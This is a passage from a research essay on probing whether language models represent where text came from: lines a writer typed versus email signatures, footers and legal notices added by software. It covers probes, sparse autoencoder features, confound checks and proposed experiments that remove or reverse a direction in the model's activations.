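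The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies the direction that supposedly shows whether a model recognises a test of its abilities. It reports that directions built from two descriptions of this concept were much less alike than directions built from one description and different test items. Changing the description could even reverse the apparent effect of model size. A researcher looking for provenance should therefore build the direction from several kinds of email and check that the results agree.

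Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that the activations contain the information. The layers that compute the next token may not use it. To find out whether they do, the researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

### Published probes of writers and sources

Some direct evidence suggests that a model represents what kind of source it is imitating. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful sources share features such as a formal style, and that a model learns to represent them as a group, or persona. They gave Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and had another model judge its answers. They then tested whether a probe could predict, from Alpaca's activations on the question alone, whether its answer would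 be truthful.

The probe did best at layer 17, with an F1 score of about 65%, and was no better than guessing on the instruction that came before every question. It beat guessing on five of the six largest topics, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the result. But 65% is modest, and the researchers think the probe may be responding to the question's style or to a false assumption in it. If so, it may not have detected an imagined source.

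They also trained small transformers on arithmetic with invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. Every equation began with a symbol for the agent that produced it. In one version, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and two nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each agent used the true meanings for a different set of operators. Probes fitted on half of the operators generalised better to the other half in the first version, where the same agents were truthful across operators.

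If this also holds for web text, a model will form a general category of software-inserted text only when such text has enough in common. Software inserts both phone signatures and web footers, but they share few words. A model might use one distinction to separate typed from inserted lines in emails and a different one on web pages, with no single distinction that covers both.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) probed six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the assistants made from them, for information about whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The table gives the chance that a classifier scores a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one, converted from the measure he reports. Guessing would give 50%.

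| Texts | Probe on activations (median) | Classifier using word frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages cut to 25 words | 83% | 89% |
| Newspaper segments | 97% | at least 99% |
| Textbook summaries | over 99% | at least 99% |

A classifier that didn't use a model's internals did at least about as well as the probes. On the chats, a probe on the average of the tokens' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, also reached about 85%. The text's vocabulary was enough to reach this accuracy, so the probes' success doesn't show that the models had computed anything about authorship.

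The probes also depended on the kind of text they were fitted on. When Laubrock applied a probe fitted on newspaper segments to the chats, it ranked the texts the wrong way round, at about 37% for the two Gemma 3 models. Evidently, some features that mark AI writing in a newspaper can mark human writing in a chat. Probes fitted on the chats transferred to the newspaper segments, but only at about 60% to 73%.

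The same reversal appeared when he fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. The model's answers improved on newspaper segments and textbook summaries but became inverted on the chats, matching the news-trained probe. A probe for inserted text could fail in the same way if it learned from email signatures that inserted text is short and was then applied to web pages, where the inserted text may be a long cookie notice.

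Other studies probe for the kind of text rather than its writer. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes could identify a passage's genre from Mistral-7B's activations better than a control task, though on only two datasets. Genre is another shortcut to rule out, because an email and a legal notice differ in genre no matter who inserted them.

The probes closest in form to a provenance probe come from research on chat assistants. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes probes that estimate, for each token, whether the model is treating it as coming from the user, the assistant or a tool. The researchers left out the tokens that mark the roles, so the probes had to work from the marked text. They fitted the probes on artificial conversations and accepted only those that also worked on real ones. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes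 fitting such probes on documents whose text stayed the same while the role changed, so topic and wording couldn't reveal the role. Unlike web pages, however, chats mark roles explicitly.

Work on artificial data suggests that a network can learn about sources without such marks. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes transformers that learned to predict sequences from a process with hidden states. A linear map from their activations recovered the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to those states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two interacting processes. The network kept a separate estimate for each. Patching experiments, which replace parts of the activations, indicated that these estimates affected its predictions.

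This is the best evidence that next-token prediction can produce separate estimates for the writer and the mail app, as the strong form of the faithful-modelling reading requires. It shows only that this is possible, since the artificial processes in the study are far simpler than the web. In one version of the study, a linear fit explained at least 83% of the variance in the ideal estimates before the network had any training, and at least 99.8% afterwards. A provenance probe therefore needs an untrained copy of the model as a baseline.

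### Features for footers and legal notices

A researcher can also look for provenance without choosing labels in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations x as a longer list h, most of whose entries are zero. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives its training penalty as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once, with λ setting the balance. Researchers call each entry of h a feature and examine which text activates it.

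Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists several that seem to respond to boilerplate. The table shows four, with the share of tokens that activate each and some of the tokens whose probability it raises most.

| Model | Automatic label, shortened | Active on | Tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | website footers, newsletter sign-ups | 0.177% | Subscribe, Cancel, Privacy |
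| GPT-2 small, layer 7 | email disclaimers | 0.038% | interstitial, artifacts |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | email signature blocks and sign-offs | 0.023% | Chinese words for "they" |
| Gemma 2B, layer 6 | legal terms and copyright notices | 0.825% | sergio, riviera, milano |

These labels are weaker evidence than they look, because language models wrote them. EleutherAI describes the usual method, in which a model receives passages that activate a feature, sometimes with the tokens the feature promotes, and writes a short explanation. For the feature labelled "email disclaimers", Neuronpedia also has a label written by another model that describes news updates and promotional emails. The promoted tokens help only sometimes. "Subscribe" fits a newsletter sign-up, but "riviera" has no obvious connection to copyright.

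Even a correct label usually describes a kind of text, not its source. The Neuronpedia entry for Gemma 2 27B groups signature blocks with sign-offs, although software inserts many signature blocks and people type many sign-offs. The label for a feature in Gemma 2 2B, also on Neuronpedia, covers sign-offs and expressions of gratitude, which are formulaic but mostly typed. None of these labels describes a provenance feature, which would respond to the line a phone adds but not to "Kind regards".

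Some features track style. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports one feature in Llama 3.2 1B for conversational and narrative fragments and another for the structures of formal or factual writing. A probe fitted to distinguish chatty emails from stiff legal notices could classify nearly all of them correctly using only these two features. Researchers can look for a better candidate for a provenance feature with Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders and related tools that Google DeepMind (2025) released and illustrated with a feature for fraudulent emails.

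### A probe for inserted text

A provenance probe first needs examples whose style does not reveal their provenance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies purpose and format independently to find out whether probes detect that a model is being tested or only that a prompt looks like an exam question. The same can be done with provenance and style, as in these invented lines.

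| | Formulaic | Chatty |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the writer | Please find the minutes attached. | ugh, train's stuck again, start without me |
| Added by software | This email may contain confidential material. | Typed with two thumbs and zero patience! |

If each cell has the same number of lines, style alone gives 50% accuracy. As with prompted labelling, the researcher needs emails whose history she knows and should leave out unclear cases. For web pages, she can use a publishing system's template files, which show exactly what the template adds.

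She fits the probe and chooses the layer using only emails, then applies the probe unchanged to lines from web pages. She gives the same task to an untrained copy of the model and to a classifier that uses word frequencies. If the probe and the word classifier both get 80% on web pages, she has learned little about the model, since a company's email notice and its website footer may both contain "All rights reserved". If the probe scores well below 50%, it has probably learned a pattern in emails that reverses on web pages, as happened with Laubrock's newspaper probe on chats.

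A further test uses the same line about the heron after each of the two introductions to the Quillby archive. The probe should score the line as inserted only after the introduction in which Quillby adds it. Since that introduction mentions automatic text, a probe might respond to the mention and score everything after it as inserted. The researcher can check this by scoring Ines's ordinary sentences in the same emails, which should still be scored as typed.

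None of this tests misattribution directly, because failing to find a distinction between typed and inserted text doesn't show that the model attributes the signature to the sender. To test that, a researcher needs a probe for the sender's own words. She could train one to distinguish the sender's sentences from quoted ones in emails that quote other people, then apply it to the signature. If the probe classified the signature as the sender's words, that would be evidence for misattribution. The result would need support from other tests, because a signature resembles neither kind of sentence and the word "my" might be enough to produce that classification.

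### Provenance or repetition

The direction for "inserted" may really be a direction for "repetitive". Software repeats itself more than people do, so a probe can use repetition as a substitute for insertion. If 80% of inserted lines and 20% of typed lines recur in many documents, a probe that detects only recurrence is 80% accurate.

Lines such as "Kind regards" and a timestamp with a username, which the labelling test also used, can show whether a probe detects provenance or only recurrence, because a probe that detects only recurrence gets all of them wrong. The Quillby test also helps, because its line appears equally often whichever introduction comes first.

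*Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) describes a probe that uses the activations at a text's last token to estimate whether the text was in the model's training data. If activations carry this information, a probe for inserted text might instead be detecting lines the model has seen before. Timestamps and invented lines guard against this too, since the model has presumably seen none of them.

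*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes an encoding probe, which reverses the usual method by reconstructing the activations from a list of properties instead of predicting a property from the activations. The researchers used it on speech models, where a speaker's identity is hard to separate from the sound of the recording. For signatures, the list would include provenance, style, position, length and how often the line occurs. If the reconstruction is just as good without provenance, the model probably doesn't represent provenance separately from the other properties.

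A defender of the strong form can reply that repetition is one of the best clues that software produced a text, so a model that represents provenance may well have learned it partly from repetition. That is fair, and it means a correlation between the two directions is not an objection in itself. But if "Kind regards" scores as high as the phone signature, the reply fails, and the stored-template reading explains the probe's success with fewer assumptions.

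### Removing and reversing the direction

Suppose the probe passes these tests. To see whether the model uses the direction, the researcher scales w to length 1, calls the result u, and lets m be the average of u·h over equal numbers of typed and inserted lines. She can then remove the distinction by setting every line to the average,

h′ = h − (u·h − m)u,

or reverse it by moving each line to the opposite side of the average,

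h″ = h − 2(u·h − m)u.

If u·h is 5 and m is 3, removal changes u·h to 3 and reversal changes it to 1. The model then continues its computation with the new activations, and she records how the probabilities of the next line change.

She has to intervene where the model is about to start the footer, so she needs a direction fitted at that position to predict whether the next line is inserted. But the activations just before a phone signature also help determine the next token, so the probe may find a direction that only favours the word "Sent". Removing that direction would make the signature rarer whichever explanation is right. The test is therefore more informative if she finds the direction in emails and removes it on web pages, where the inserted lines begin with other words.

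A further check is to push the model along the direction in different contexts. If the direction represents "software adds the next line", this should make a copyright line or a share prompt more likely at the end of a news story, and the phone signature more likely at the end of a phone email. If it also makes "Sent from my iPhone" more likely under the news story, the direction is tied to that string.

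Typed closings provide the comparison. Let Δg be the change in a line's log-odds after the intervention, and let

D = Δg(inserted line) − Δg(typed closing).

For example, if removal cuts the phone signature from 20% to 5% but "Kind regards" only from 40% to 38%, D is about −1.5. If both fall by the same amount in log-odds, D is zero, and the intervention has probably disrupted email endings in general.

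Random changes to activations can also affect the output, so the direction must have a larger effect than they do. In similar experiments, Laubrock compared the direction for AI authorship with 50 random directions and with 50 differences between random halves of the texts. He also recorded how often a change pushed the activations outside the range that real texts produce, where a model's behaviour may mean little.

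If removal has no effect, the model may not use the distinction, or it may also encode it along another direction. The researcher can fit a new probe to the altered activations and remove the direction it finds, repeating until no linear probe succeeds.

The readings predict different results. The table uses the strong form of the faithful-modelling reading, since the weak form makes no prediction about activations.

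| Test | Misattribution | Faithful modelling, strong form | Stored template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on signatures, tested on footers | near chance once style is balanced | well above chance | succeeds only on lines that recur |
| Quillby's line, added or typed | same score | higher score if added | same score |
| Probe for the sender's words, tested on signatures | scores them as the sender's | scores them as not the sender's | no consistent result |
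| Removing the direction | signatures and typed closings change together | inserted lines become rarer, typed closings do not | recurring lines of both kinds become rarer |
| Reversing the direction before an inserted line | no change specific to inserted lines | the model continues as if the writer were still typing | recurring lines give way to unusual ones |
| Result that would count against it | the model scores signatures as not the sender's and uses this when writing | no probe separates the two versions of Quillby's line, although one for the device succeeds | the score for a new line depends on who added it |

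The misattribution and stored-template explanations share several predictions, so failing to find provenance inside the model would not distinguish between them. Probing for the sender's own words is the best way to tell them apart, despite its problems.

### What a signature implies about its sender

A model might also use the signature to form an impression of the sender. In Morgan's experiment, people who saw the iPhone line thought typing was harder for the sender, but they rated his intelligence almost the same as people who didn't see it did. A similar test on a model would compare its internal estimate of the device with its estimate of the sender's character.

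The researcher first fits two probes on emails without signatures. One estimates whether the sender is using a phone or a computer, and the other whether the sender is considerate. She then adds a line that could be evidence about both, such as "Sent from my phone. Please forgive any typos." In one version, Ines's mail program adds the line to every email sent from a phone, and she can't remove it. In the other, Ines types it herself. The activations on her message can't reflect a line that comes after it, so the researcher applies the probes at the start of Ines's next email.

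| Estimate | Program adds the line | Ines types the line |
|---|---|---|
| She was using a phone | rises | rises |
| She is considerate | does not change | rises |

These are the changes one would expect from a model that knows who wrote the apology. A model that misattributes the line would raise its estimate of her considerateness in both versions. Let Δc be the change in that estimate when the line is present, measured separately for each version. The score is then

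T = Δc(typed) − Δc(added).

If the estimate rises by 0.6 standard deviations when Ines types the line and by 0.1 when the program supplies it, T is 0.5. A T of zero with a clear rise in both versions suggests misattribution. But a polite word such as "forgive" may raise the probe's score whoever the sender is, so the researcher should take the same reading at the start of an email from Omar. If his score rises as much as hers, the probe is responding to the words rather than to an estimate of Ines. A stored template would produce a T of zero with no rise in either version, but so would a model that barely tracks character.

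The real iPhone signature is less suitable for this test. iPhone owners may differ from other people in age or income, so a model could correctly infer something about a sender from a line she never chose. A line added by an invented program that everyone in the archive uses has no such associations.

The trait test can also use the provenance direction. When the program adds the apology, the researcher reverses this direction at the apology's tokens so that the model treats the line as typed. If the model's assessment of the sender depends on who wrote the line, its estimate of Ines's considerateness should then rise towards the level it has when she types the apology herself. Such a rise would be strong evidence that the model uses provenance, even if it never emits a signature.
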